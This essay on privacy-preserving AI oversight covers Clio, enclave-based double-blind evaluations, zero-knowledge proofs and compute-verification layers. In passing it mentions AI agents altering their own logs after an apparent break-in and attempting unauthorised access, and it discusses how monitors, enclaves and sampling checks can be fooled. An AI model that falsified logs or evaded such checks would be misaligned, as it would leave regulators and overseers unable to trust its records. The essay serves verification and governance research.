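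The case depends on this last premise. If safety questions usually required revealing the underlying data, the other premises would show only that safety requires a large loss of privacy. Nobody has counted the questions, so the claim that most can be answered without revealing the data is a guess. Even when only a short answer is revealed, something still has to examine the data, as the dog has to sniff the traveller's bag. The people whose data is examined have to trust whoever built the tool, just as the traveller has to trust whoever trained the dog.

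### A letter and an AI agent

Trask and colleagues say a system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces predetermined rules about who may know what, when they may know it, and what they may do with the knowledge. They describe three obstacles. Once someone receives a copy of the data, they can do almost anything with it. One fact is often hard to share without revealing others, as with the driving licence. And an overseer who sees everything in order to prevent misuse is well placed to misuse what they see.

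Structured transparency has five parts, each of which can be explained using the example of a mailed letter. They also apply to the drug company from the earlier example, whose agents run on 10,000 rented chips. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether any of the agents has tried to get into a computer system without permission.

| Part | In a letter | For the drug company's agents |
|---|---|---|
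| Input privacy: those who process the information cannot see it | The envelope | Software checks the agents' logs, and no outsider can read them |
| Output privacy: the recipient cannot work back from the answer to the data | Leaving sensitive details out of the letter | The regulator receives only a yes or a no |
| Input verification: the information comes from a source the recipient trusts | The signature | Outside services sign their own records of the agents' visits |
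| Output verification: the processing happened as agreed | The wax seal | The regulator gets evidence that the agreed test ran on all the logs |
| Flow governance: nobody can change the rules without authority | A safe whose combination only the recipient knows | The company and the regulator must both approve any new question |

The signature and the seal do nearly the same job on a letter, because a postal service only carries the words, but they do different jobs for the agents' logs, which a program has to process. The logs may be genuine while somebody has replaced the checking program with one that always returns "no". Or the program may be intact while an agent has altered its log, as OpenAI's agents did in some of the transcripts from the Hugging Face break-in. Either failure would falsely reassure the regulator.

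Output privacy is harder than it looks, because short answers add up. If the regulator could ask any yes-or-no question it liked, each answer could halve the remaining possibilities. Twenty answers could then pick out one secret molecule from a list of a million:

2^20 = 1,048,576

The company therefore needs a limit on the number of questions as well as on their subject.

The software may have to read a lot to answer the question about permission. An agent testing the drug company's own defences does much the same things as an intruder, and its log may not show whether anyone authorised the test, so the software would have to check the company's contracts too. The regulator would still learn only whether the answer is yes or no.

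Several tools could let software do this without anyone reading the files. These tools include forms of encryption that allow calculations on data that stays encrypted, and secure enclaves, which are protected parts of a chip that run a program without letting the machine's owner read or alter it. Trask and colleagues argued that an auditor could use such tools to search a company's accounts for signs of fraud and learn only the results of the agreed tests. They acknowledged that the field still lacked the general-purpose software needed for widespread use.

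### Drexler's threat detector

In *Security without Dystopia*, Drexler sketches a system for detecting plots such as hijackings, bombings and biological attacks without mass surveillance. AI systems inside a secure boundary could use rich sources of information and follow any clue, but could report only specific signs of a threat. Human investigators could then ask a limited number of questions about that case. Strong evidence of a serious threat would unlock more information, much as a subpoena does.

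Suppose the software connects an odd laboratory order with a stolen identity card and reports those two facts under a case number, without the buyer's name. An investigator asks whether the buyer works for a licensed laboratory, and the answer is no. Drexler suggests that sensitive steps should require agreement from several parties, each holding part of a digital key. If they agree to identify the buyer, the system reveals the name and the buyer's recent orders. It doesn't reveal the buyer's medical records or political opinions, because questions about them are not on the permitted list.

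Drexler expects limits on the number of questions to block mass surveillance. If investigators in a country of 100 million adults may ask 10,000 questions a year, and each concerns one person, they can look into at most one adult in 10,000 that year. But "Who attended the protest?" is also one question, and it covers everyone. The limit therefore works only with a filter on what investigators may ask.

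The same limit could leave real threats unexamined. If the software flagged one innocent person in a thousand, the false-alarm rate in the earlier example of Bostrom's freedom tags, it would flag 100,000 innocent people in this country, or ten for every question the investigators may ask. Drexler gives no error rates, but he says that a larger version of the design would be more complex and have more possible points of failure.

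Drexler's design also conflicts with Buterin's first premise. It restricts what leaves the secure boundary, but the boundary would still hold an enormous amount of data, and a thief or a new government that broke it would get everything inside. Buterin would leave the data with its owners and have them prove only what others need to know. His example is Privacy Pools, which uses cryptography to stop hackers from laundering stolen money while keeping the details of honest users' funds private.

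Buterin's approach is safer for honest people, and it works when people want something that requires the proof, such as access to a payment system. It is much less useful against plots, because plotters have no reason to volunteer evidence. Somebody would have to collect the evidence or install the detector on people's own devices, as proposals to scan phones would do.

### Studying conversations without reading them

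Anthropic has built a narrower system called Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights. As *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes it, a model reads each conversation and writes a short answer to a question, such as what the user wants help with, leaving out private details. Software groups similar answers and discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. A model then writes a title and summary for each group, and another check removes any group whose summary contains private information. Analysts see the summaries but not the conversations. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

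To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. Clio reconstructed the topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. But detecting danger usually requires knowing about conduct, and Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns readers not to cite the old accuracy figures for questions about how a model behaved or how a user felt. It also says that the summaries sometimes "assume the worst". For example, they may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". The 94% figure is therefore weak evidence that Clio could measure how often AI does something dangerous.

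Tamkin and colleagues audited 5,000 conversations and found no groups containing private data. In 2026 Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users from summaries the company was about to publish. The team identified nobody, though it linked one group to a popular open-source project.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio they ran themselves, using artificial medical chats mixed with real conversations from a public dataset. Even knowing only a target's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the medical history in up to 65% of cases, and the histories they extracted were almost never wrong. The AI meant to catch private details missed major leaks. The attack worked on fewer chats when Clio analysed a larger collection.

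The results differ mainly because the attackers had different powers. The Imperial team worked from published summaries, while Annamalai and colleagues could also influence the data that went into the system. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but too difficult to be worthwhile. Annamalai and colleagues reply that giving outside researchers access increases the number of people with the means and motive to try. Anthropic is probably right about a curious neighbour, but an intelligence service might go to great lengths to get one politician's medical history.

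A mathematical guarantee would settle much of this dispute. Clio has none, and *Urania* (2025) describes a similar system that does, based on differential privacy. In its simplest form, differential privacy requires that changing one person's data can multiply the probability of any output by no more than a fixed factor:

P(output with the person's data) ≤ e^ε × P(output without it)

The designer chooses ε, and a smaller value means more privacy. If ε is 1, the factor is about 2.7. An attacker who thinks there is a 10% chance that someone has an illness could not rationally raise that estimate above about 23% after seeing the output, however clever the attacker is.

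The guarantee also protects a lone criminal. If an alarm has a 1% chance of going off when one user's conversations are left out of the data, including them can raise that chance to at most 2.7%. A system with such a strong guarantee can be used to study how millions of people use AI, but it cannot reliably detect a single user who is planning an attack.

Anthropic therefore removes some of the protections when it uses Clio to enforce its rules. This version has no minimum group size and no final privacy check, and its results can be traced to individual accounts. A small number of authorised staff can see these results and may read conversations that appear to break the rules. The method has caught abuse that nobody would have noticed in a single chat, such as a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam. Anthropic tells users that Clio gives its employees no access to raw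 conversations, which is true of the research version but not always true after a safety alert.

### Who chooses the question

Privacy tools can serve a bad purpose very well. Trask and colleagues point out that a malevolent organisation could train an algorithm on people's online activity without seeing their data, then use the results to manipulate those people. They say one must still ask "ideal for whom?" even if a system perfectly enforces an ideal flow of information.

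One proposal is to divide control among several keyholders. With household electricity meters, for example, this could mean giving some control to consumer or privacy organisations, which are unlikely to help a company exploit its customers. The choice of keyholders matters more than their number. If a company and a government both want to read a critic's messages, they can both approve the search, so somebody who represents the critic needs a key too.

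In early 2026 Anthropic invited outside groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR to write their own questions for Clio, each covering about 250,000 conversations. Their contracts let them publish findings that embarrassed the company. Anthropic could review the work only to protect users' privacy and its own confidential information, prevent misuse, and check accuracy. This gave the groups some control, but Anthropic still selected them, approved each study's design and examined the summaries before handing them over.

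### Dangers nobody asked about

A preset list of questions can miss a new danger, and it can also miss a known one if a check fails. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a failure. Roughly 50,000 contractors had access to models without the usual blocking of dangerous requests. The setting that switched off the blocking also switched off the logging of flagged messages, so the only way to find those messages later was to search the raw transcripts. Anthropic still had transcripts, and it ran a model over what the contractors had written. It could not have done this if it had kept only the answers to its preset checks.

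Tamkin and colleagues designed Clio partly to deal with unexpected dangers. An analyst can look through groups of similar conversations to see what people are doing, without first deciding what to look for. Anthropic used it this way in October 2024, after releasing a model that could operate a computer. But Clio only forms a group from many similar conversations, and they concede that it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, which could be the case that matters most.

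Drexler replies that the AI could follow any clue and be restricted only in what it reports. This is better than a fixed search, but the permitted reports must include something like "unusual, and possibly dangerous", or the AI could detect a new threat and be unable to report it. Such a vague category would produce many false alarms. Drexler also suggests sealing old records, which investigators could open only with special permission. That would have preserved the contractors' transcripts without leaving them open to every employee, though someone could still steal the archive.

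### What the public can check

Outsiders traced the RubyGems flood to OpenAI because they could examine the packages themselves. If a verifier had announced only that the company's agents had passed its test, outsiders would have had to trust the verifier. Anthropic had a milder version of this problem when it worked with outside researchers. The researchers tested their questions on a public collection of chats, where they could compare the results with the conversations. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories when Clio applied them to Claude users' conversations, and the errors were hard to catch because nobody could read those conversations.

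Defenders of privacy reply that the public should be able to inspect the system, even though the data stays hidden. Drexler argues that the more open a system's design and operation are, the more assurance it can give to parties who distrust each other. In a September 2025 essay translated by ChainCatcher, Buterin calls for open-source software and hardware that users can ideally verify for themselves. Otherwise, he warns, people will have to judge the system by whether they trust whoever built it.

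Trask and colleagues offer elections as a model. An authority can publish the result with cryptographic evidence that lets each voter confirm that their vote was counted, without revealing anyone's choice. This works because voters know how they voted. The public doesn't know what a company's agents did, but the operators of websites the agents visited might. RubyGems, for example, could check whether the packages it received appear in the logs that a verifier examined. This would expose missing records, but only for services whose operators knew about the visits and kept their own records.

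Clio does not yet meet this standard. Anthropic has published the prompts and the outputs of the three outside studies, so critics can examine the method and build a copy to attack, as Annamalai and colleagues did. But the conversations and all the computation stay on Anthropic's servers, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company changed the published method when running it or left out any conversations.

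## Secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs

Anthropic could prove to outsiders that it runs the published version of Clio without letting them read any conversations. It could run Clio in a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that can show outsiders which program it is running. It could also use a zero-knowledge proof, which proves mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Neither method would show that Anthropic had included every conversation, because both check only what the program did with the data it was given.

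An enclave slows a computation by only a few per cent, but the verifier has to trust the people who make the chip and the people who house it. A zero-knowledge proof removes most of the need for that trust, but so far it requires far too much computation for routine use with large models.

### A secret model and secret questions

Suppose a government agency wants to test a company's unreleased model with 500 questions it has written to find out whether AI models will help people make biological weapons. If the agency sends the questions to the company's servers, they may end up in the next model's training data, and that model's score would then mean little. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares this to a student peeking at an exam. The problem seems common. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research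 that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. The company could give the agency the model's weights instead, but then anyone who broke into the agency could steal the model.

With an enclave, neither has to hand its secret to the other:

1. The agency and the company agree on a program. It will put the questions to the model, grade the answers, report how many requests the model refused, and delete everything else.
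2. One of them rents a machine with an enclave from a cloud provider. Whoever rents it can switch the enclave off but gets no other advantage.
3. As the machine starts, the chip measures each layer of software before running it. Measuring means calculating a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character.
4. The chip signs the list of fingerprints with a private key, which it derives from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it. This signed list is the attestation. The agency and the company each check that the manufacturer vouches for the key and that the fingerprints match the program they agreed on. Each also supplies a random number for the chip to include, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one.
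5. If everything matches, the company sends its weights and the agency sends its questions, encrypted so that only this enclave can read them. The chip keeps its memory encrypted with a temporary key, which it destroys when the enclave stops.
6. The program runs, the agreed result leaves, and the enclave shuts down.

If the model refused 488 of the 500 requests, the agency learns that number, and so does the company if they agreed to share it. The agency never sees the weights, the company never sees the questions, and the cloud provider sees only encrypted data.

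Attestation shows which program ran, but people still have to judge whether that program is safe. If it allowed remote logins, for example, an administrator could change it after the chip had signed the list. Both parties therefore need to read the source code. They also need to be able to compile it into exactly the same program, because otherwise they can't tell which software a fingerprint belongs to. They can ask someone they trust to do this, and one honest person who gets a different fingerprint is enough to expose a substitution.

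This is awkward when the code contains trade secrets. Trask and colleagues suggest that the company black out the sensitive parts, while software in the enclave confirms that the hidden code uses only approved operations. Adding two tables of numbers, for example, reveals no secrets and cannot send the agency's questions anywhere.

An enclave protects its inputs, but its output may need separate protection. The Government Digital Service's *Using privacy enhancing technologies to enable international data sharing* (2025) describes a British pilot in which an enclave adds up figures from two sites without showing either site the other's raw numbers. The designers also added random noise to the totals, with an ε of 1 as in the earlier differential privacy example, and hid any result below five.

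The agency's test also would not show that the company's customers get the model the agency tested. The company could publish a fingerprint of the weights it brought to the test, but somebody would still have to compare that fingerprint with the model on the company's ordinary servers.

### The pilots of 2024 and 2026

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tried a version of this procedure in 2024 with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the pilot in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Neither side used real secrets, so GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows from a set of biology questions stood in for the institute's confidential tests. The evaluation ran on an H100, an NVIDIA AI chip, in Microsoft's cloud.

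Each side first provided a mock version of its material, with the right format but invented contents, so that a researcher could write the test program without access to the original. Both sides then reviewed and signed the code. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the material into the enclave, running the test and delivering the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, so people spent about 96% of the time reaching agreement.

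The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and carry it out this way. It is weak evidence about security, because it involved nothing worth stealing. It also left out some harder problems. The outside researcher could see the model's whole architecture (how its parts fit together), which a company would normally want to hide. The pilot did not use a large cluster, where the timing of messages between chips might reveal something about the model.

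OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 pilot did not reach its central goal, for two organisations to protect their actual secrets. Google DeepMind and AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, reached that goal in 2026 with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of DeepMind's smaller commercial models. AVERI tested it with questions from MLCommons, which produces AI benchmarks. No model had ever processed the questions, which covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Only AVERI could decrypt the questions and the model's answers, and its staff graded the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content.

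The secrets were real this time, but the protection had gaps, which Trask and colleagues describe. AVERI could not inspect all the code, because Google would have had to rewrite too much of its software to use only open components. AVERI knew this and went ahead. Outsiders also could not exactly reproduce the enclave's operating system, and Google's own service signed and verified the attestation report.

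Google therefore owned the model, the cloud and the service that verified the enclave. The usual argument for enclaves is that a cloud provider could not read the data unless it colluded with the chip's manufacturer. Here the cloud provider was the company that was not supposed to see the questions. The arrangement was still probably better than sending the questions to Google's ordinary servers and relying on a promise not to keep them. But an agency that distrusted Google would want another company's cloud and an independent attestation service. The 2024 pilot was better in this respect, since Anthropic did not own the cloud, and Microsoft and NVIDIA owned the attestation services.

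In both pilots, the human work took longer than the computation. Trask and colleagues now see legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, and hope for something as simple as the padlock icon in a web browser. NIST, the US standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on private AI evaluations and expects the research to inform voluntary standards.

### Whom one still has to trust

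An enclave means the agency and the company don't have to trust each other with their secrets, but both must trust several other parties. The chip's designer could leave a hidden weakness in it, by accident or on purpose. The manufacturer, often a different company, could make a chip that differs from the design. Whoever holds the keys used to certify chips could certify a fake one. Whoever controls the building can physically access the machine.

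Outsiders cannot rebuild the lowest layers of software, because the chip companies keep the source code secret. Trask and colleagues point out two limits on how a company could abuse this secrecy. Every customer gets the same version of these layers, so a cloud provider can't prepare a special one for one victim. The attestation also depends on the version number, so a verifier can refuse chips that run an old, insecure version.

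Enclaves are harder to protect from someone with physical access to the machines. Researchers with that access have publicly broken commercial enclaves, as Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* recounts. This undermines the argument that a cloud provider would need the manufacturer's help to break into one.

Business partners can often accept that risk. A cloud provider that tampered with one customer's server would risk lawsuits and losing its other customers, usually for little gain. Customers can also choose a provider that has no interest in their secrets.

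When rival states inspect each other, the country under inspection probably controls the building that houses the chips. It may have expert laboratories, years to work and a military reason to cheat, and no court can make it pay damages. The two sides would also distrust different parts of the system. If American chips ran in a Chinese data centre, American inspectors would worry about who had access to the machines, while Chinese officials would worry about the American company that designed the chips and certified their keys, because its government might be able to compel it to help.

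In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of relying on features built into chips. They want engineers to develop open designs that many experts have vetted, and ways to scan a finished chip to check that it matches its design. Countries might have to replace existing chips that are not secure enough.

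Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, also finds a substantial but narrowing gap between today's commercial attestation and attestation that could withstand a state with physical access. Ansari thinks the goal should be hardware that reveals tampering, like that used by nuclear inspectors, since nobody can make tamper-proof hardware. That would be enough for many purposes, because inspectors who find that someone has opened a sealed machine can treat that as a violation without knowing what the person did. But it would not help a company whose weights had already been copied.

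### From one chip to a rack

Ansari's April 2026 review also concludes that enclaves on AI chips suit only small tasks, because they do not yet work across several chips. This limit, which Ansari took from an earlier paper, no longer holds.

NVIDIA notes that the H100 generation already has a mode that protects eight chips together, although it does not encrypt the links between them. The newer B200 and B300 systems protect up to eight chips and encrypt the links too, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. NVIDIA's latest system, Vera Rubin, extends a single protected area across a rack of 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors. The Chinese news site Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reported that NVIDIA also extended the technology to racks of its previous generation on October 21, 2026.

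The protection reduces performance only slightly. NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance. In its own test on a B300 system, with a model of 397 billion weights, output per chip fell by between 1% and 7.5%, depending on the number of simultaneous users and the length of their prompts. These are the vendor's figures for one model, but even a 7.5% loss would be acceptable for a safety test.

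A government could therefore test a large model inside an enclave today, which the 2024 pilot did not attempt. Checking a whole training run is another matter. The 10,000 chips in the drug company example would fill about 139 of the new racks:

10,000 ÷ 72 ≈ 139

Each rack would be its own protected area, and someone would have to secure the traffic between racks and combine their attestations. Trask and colleagues describe clusters of many protected machines as the next step. The single-chip limit is out of date, but Ansari still seems right that enclaves are not ready to be used to verify the training of a leading model.

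### What a zero-knowledge proof proves

A standard illustration uses a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. Their owner wants to convince a colour-blind friend that they differ. The friend holds one in each hand, puts them behind their back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, the owner could only guess, and would have about one chance in a million of being right twenty times in a row. After twenty correct answers the friend can be confident that the balls differ, but still doesn't know which one is red.

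A company can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular model produced a given output from a given input. It first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a kind of fingerprint that fixes what they are without revealing them. Software then turns the model's calculation into a very long list of equations covering every addition and multiplication. The company proves that it knows weights that match the commitment and satisfy all the equations. The verifier does not have to trust the company's chips or enter its building.

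The proof can't hide anything that the statement being proved reveals. Suppose a model has a single weight and multiplies every input by it. If the verifier sees that an input of 3 produced an output of 21, they can work out that the weight is 7, however good the cryptography is. A real model has billions of weights, so one answer reveals very little about them, but what the verifier learns accumulates over many answers, as it did for the drug company's regulator.

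Zero-knowledge proofs for AI models usually hide the weights but not the architecture. They also do not show that the model is safe or that the company never runs a different one.

A zero-knowledge proof can hide the company's weights from the government agency, but it cannot by itself hide the agency's questions from the company, which usually has to run the model on them to produce the proof. This makes it unsuitable for the secret exam, whereas an enclave can hide both the weights and the questions. Zero-knowledge proofs suit cases in which only the company has something to hide, such as proving that its chips are running an approved model.

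### A millionfold cost

In 2026, a researcher studying the AI 2040 plan measured how long it took to prove that a committed model had generated a given token (a word or part of a word). Producing the proof took over a million times as long as running the model. At that rate, proving a one-second calculation would take about 12 days. The test used tiny models and short inputs and hid only the weights, so it is a rough guide to how long proofs would take for a large model. But the result fits the view of Yonadav Shavit, an earlier writer on verification whom Ansari cites. Shavit considered zero-knowledge proofs too inefficient to check training, and proposed a neutral computing cluster that both sides trust.

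The researcher was more hopeful, because a company would not have to prove everything. It could commit to all its outputs, after which the verifier would pick a few at random and demand proofs of those. If the company set aside 0.1% of its compute for this, it could prove one token in a billion:

0.001 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1 ÷ 1,000,000,000

Even with such a small check, the company could not cheat on a large scale without a serious risk of being caught, because it could not know in advance which tokens the verifier would choose.

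One of the people who worked on AI 2040's verification proposals admitted overlooking this possibility, then consulted specialists in zero-knowledge proofs. Their correction was that a model bases each new token on all the text before it, so the proof has to cover the earlier tokens as well. If there are 10,000 of them, the proof takes another 10,000 times as much compute, and the same 0.1% of compute would cover only one token in ten trillion. The specialists added that solutions were on the way.

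The researcher was not convinced the extra work was necessary. While a model writes, it stores its intermediate results for the earlier text to avoid recalculating them. The company could commit to those stored results too, and then prove only the step the verifier picked.

But as the researcher recognised, this gives a dishonest company far more room to hide data, because the stored results for one token take up around 30 kilobytes, compared with a few bytes for the token itself. The researcher estimates that the company could pass tens of terabytes between its racks before it should expect to be caught, instead of a few gigabytes. The researcher still finds that acceptable for preventing secret training. It is less reassuring for keeping weights from leaking, because the trillion-weight model in the earlier example takes up only one terabyte.

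Random sampling makes zero-knowledge proofs look much less hopeless than the millionfold figure suggests, but nobody in this exchange had tried the method on a large model. AI chips can also give slightly different results when they repeat a calculation, and it is unclear how much of this a proof could tolerate. Another problem is that if programmers leave out one of the equations by mistake, a company may be able to prove something false without anyone noticing. Such errors have turned up in real systems. A verifier therefore has to trust whoever wrote the equations, or check them. Checking would be difficult, but if the equations are public, each state can have its own experts do it without access to the other's data centres.

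## Checking how AI chips are used

An enclave or a zero-knowledge proof can show what a program did with the data it received, but not what a company's other chips were doing at the time. Compute verification is meant to fill this gap. Inspectors check owners' claims about where their AI chips are and how the chips are used. Researchers call the party under inspection the prover and the inspecting party the verifier. In an agreement between two countries, each country would be both prover and verifier.

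### What a verifier needs to know

Suppose the drug company that rented 10,000 chips for a month declares that it used them to simulate molecules and run agents, and that it trained no models. The verifier needs to know whether the declaration is true, whether it covers everything the 10,000 chips did, and whether the company has other chips it hasn't declared. Baker and colleagues treat these as separate problems because each requires different evidence.

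The verifier can test the declaration by rerunning a sample of the declared work and checking whether the results match. But this won't reveal work that the company left out. By the earlier calculation, 10,000 chips running at 40% of capacity perform about 10^25 operations in a month. If the declared work adds up to 6 × 10^24 operations, and the electricity meters suggest that the chips were busy all month, then about 4 × 10^24 operations are missing from the declaration.

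There may be an innocent explanation, such as inefficient software. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, because the verifier needs a good estimate of how many operations and how much power a task should use.

Even if equipment inside a known data centre gives a perfect account of these 10,000 chips, it can't find chips in a building that nobody has declared. To find those, governments would have to follow chips from the factory, study satellite images and rely on their intelligence agencies.

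The verifier may also need to know whether the declared work was allowed. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, gives examples of what a company might have to prove: that certain chips ran only inference, that a model in use is one that passed certain tests, or that a training run followed agreed code and data.

### Six layers of evidence

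Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, which excludes anyone running a model at home. They propose six largely independent layers of verification. In principle, each layer could verify compliance on its own if states built it fully.

| Layer | What it can reveal | Whom the verifier must trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The most detailed record of what each chip did | The chips' designers and manufacturers | Some versions are common, but they have severe security problems when rival states are involved |
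| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The makers of the taps and of the computers that analyse the data | Engineers could add some to existing chips; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Physical measurements, such as power use | The makers of the sensors and of a separate cluster that reruns declared work | Technical problems remain, and somebody must make and install the sensors |
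| Whistleblower programmes | What staff know | Staff who know of a violation and will report it | Ready to start, but nobody knows how well they would work |
| Interviews with staff | What staff say, including contradictions | Interviewers who can recognise a lie | Inspectors have done this in other fields; effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Information from informants, hacking and intercepted messages | The verifier's own agencies | Already exists; other countries can't easily check the findings |

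The three layers that rely on people are the closest to ready, but it is hard to say how often they would catch a violation. A whistleblower programme works only if someone outside the small group directing the violation knows about it and dares to report it. The technical layers could eventually be much more precise, but Baker and colleagues think states could probably get around them until researchers make substantial progress.

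Combining layers helps a lot if they really are independent. Suppose each has an even chance of detecting a violation. All six would miss it only once in 64 times, so together they would detect it about 98% of the time:

1 − 0.5^6 ≈ 0.98

The 50% figure is invented, and the layers wouldn't be completely independent. For example, a government that frightened its engineers into silence would weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. If both failed, the combined chance of detection would fall to 94%, still far higher than the 50% for any single layer.

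### A second processor beside the AI chip

Baker and colleagues mention a design called the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), a small security processor that sits beside an AI chip in a tamper-resistant case. The processor can show outsiders what the chip has done and guarantee what it will do in future, for instance that the chip won't be used in a training run above a certain size.

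Two rival countries would have to trust this processor. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that the countries could examine an existing design together or develop a new one, justifying every choice to each other. If they couldn't cooperate that closely, each could supply its own processor, and the device would lock whenever the two gave different outputs. Each country could also supply its own case, with one inside the other. In the paper's illustration, this duplication might raise the cost of the security equipment from 5% to 10% of the cost of the chip, which Aarne and Petrie think countries could accept.

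Somebody could alter even well-designed devices during manufacture, so Aarne and Petrie want international inspectors in the factories, independent tests of every security processor, and a register of relevant chips and data centres. Customers would receive devices at random, so nobody could arrange to buy a batch they had tampered with.

Naci Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks the search for processors that both sides trust is mostly a mistake. In a June 2026 working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya points out that arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build mutually trusted electronics for inspecting nuclear weapons, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Researchers have also shown that a manufacturer could sabotage a chip in ways nearly impossible to detect,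 even with an electron microscope.

Under Cankaya's proposal, each side would use a computer it trusts, and the two sides would then compare the results. They would have to inspect together only simple parts without software, such as a joint in a glass fibre that splits a beam of light in two. This is close to Aarne and Petrie's idea of paired processors. But Cankaya's equipment would sit outside the AI chips, so engineers could add it to existing data centres, whereas a mature FlexHEG would probably have to come with new hardware.

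### Recording and rerunning a request

Cankaya's scheme is designed to let a country prove what its chips did without showing anyone its data. Suppose two countries agree that a data centre will run only approved models, and a customer asks one of those models to translate a contract. The check would work like this:

1. A network tap on the cable between the chips and the outside world records the contract, the translation and everything else that passes.
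2. The tap turns each batch of data into a hash, the kind of short fingerprint that enclaves use, and sends only the hash to the verifier. This commits the data centre's owner, which keeps the data, to that record.
3. Some time afterwards, the verifier chooses hashes at random. The owner must produce the data behind them, and fails the check if it can't.
4. The data goes to a small isolated cluster in the same building, which runs the same model on the same contract.
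5. The cluster compares its translation with the recorded one and checks that the model is on the approved list. If everything matches, the verifier learns only that the check succeeded. If not, the two countries investigate.

The contract never leaves the building, even in encrypted form. The verifier doesn't have to decide in advance what to look for, because it can run better software on the old records later, as long as the owner still has them.

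Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting a tap on every wire that carries information in or out of a data centre, to send hashes of the data to a verifier. The data centre's owner will worry that a tap built by a foreign government might send out more than hashes. The owner can therefore split the fibre that leaves the tap, receive the same signal as the verifier, and recalculate every hash from its own copy of the data.

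The isolated cluster works on the same principle. It consists of at least three small clusters, one trusted by the owner, one by the verifier and one by a third party, and it releases a verdict only if they agree. The chip that repeats the translation never receives the original translation, so it can't copy it.

A rerun can differ slightly from an honest original because AI chips round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the last digits. Cankaya's solution is for the owner to record what determines the order: the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the last, a single whole number, changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has demonstrated exact reruns on a model with 4 billion weights, though a trillion-weight model would be 250 times larger.

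The scheme would also check how models are used, because Cankaya thinks that totals, such as the number of operations in a training run or the share of chips doing inference, reveal too little about whether a country is keeping an agreement. The rules might ban certain uses of an approved model, or require models to reason in text that people can read. Checking that a model is on a list is simple, but deciding whether a conversation was part of a fraud takes judgement, which AI inspectors would have to exercise millions of times a day. Cankaya asks whether this is "trying too much". It probably is for a first agreement. A rule that certain chips may only run inference would be much easier to check.

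### How many checks are enough

As with zero-knowledge proofs, a small random sample is enough to detect cheating on a large scale. Suppose a share p of all computations breaks the rules. A random check then has a chance of 1 − p of landing on an innocent one, and n checks in a row all land on innocent ones with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of detecting at least one violation is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

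Cankaya works out some examples:

| Number of checks | Chance of detection if 1% of computations break the rules | If 0.1% do |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% |

The formula doesn't include the total number of computations, so three thousand checks are as informative about a billion computations as about a million. As data centres grow, a smaller share of their computations needs to be checked.

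Aarne and Petrie use the same arithmetic for the manufacture of FlexHEG devices. They suggest that inspectors take apart or extensively test about one finished device in a thousand. If somebody has slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the inspectors have a 63% chance of picking at least one:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1,000 ≈ 0.63

In this version, p is the share of devices tested and n is the number of compromised ones. A single compromised device would have only a 0.1% chance of being tested. This is a weakness because, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, one such device might be enough to steal a powerful model. Random tests are much better at catching someone who needs thousands of compromised chips for a secret training run.

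Sampling has the same weakness when the verifier checks computations. Cankaya considers 200,000 chips that answer about 17 billion requests a day. If the verifier checks a sample of 11,000 requests and finds nothing wrong, it can be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules. That is impressive for checking about one request in 1.6 million, but 0.028% of 17 billion is nearly 5 million requests, and a person who wants help with a weapon may need only a few. Sampling can therefore support a limit on large training projects, but it can't replace a company's own screening for misuse.

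The formula also assumes that the software detects every violation it checks. If it detects only half, the verifier needs about twice as many checks for the same confidence. False alarms are another problem. If equipment faults cause one check in 10,000 to fail, 11,000 daily checks will produce about one false alarm a day.

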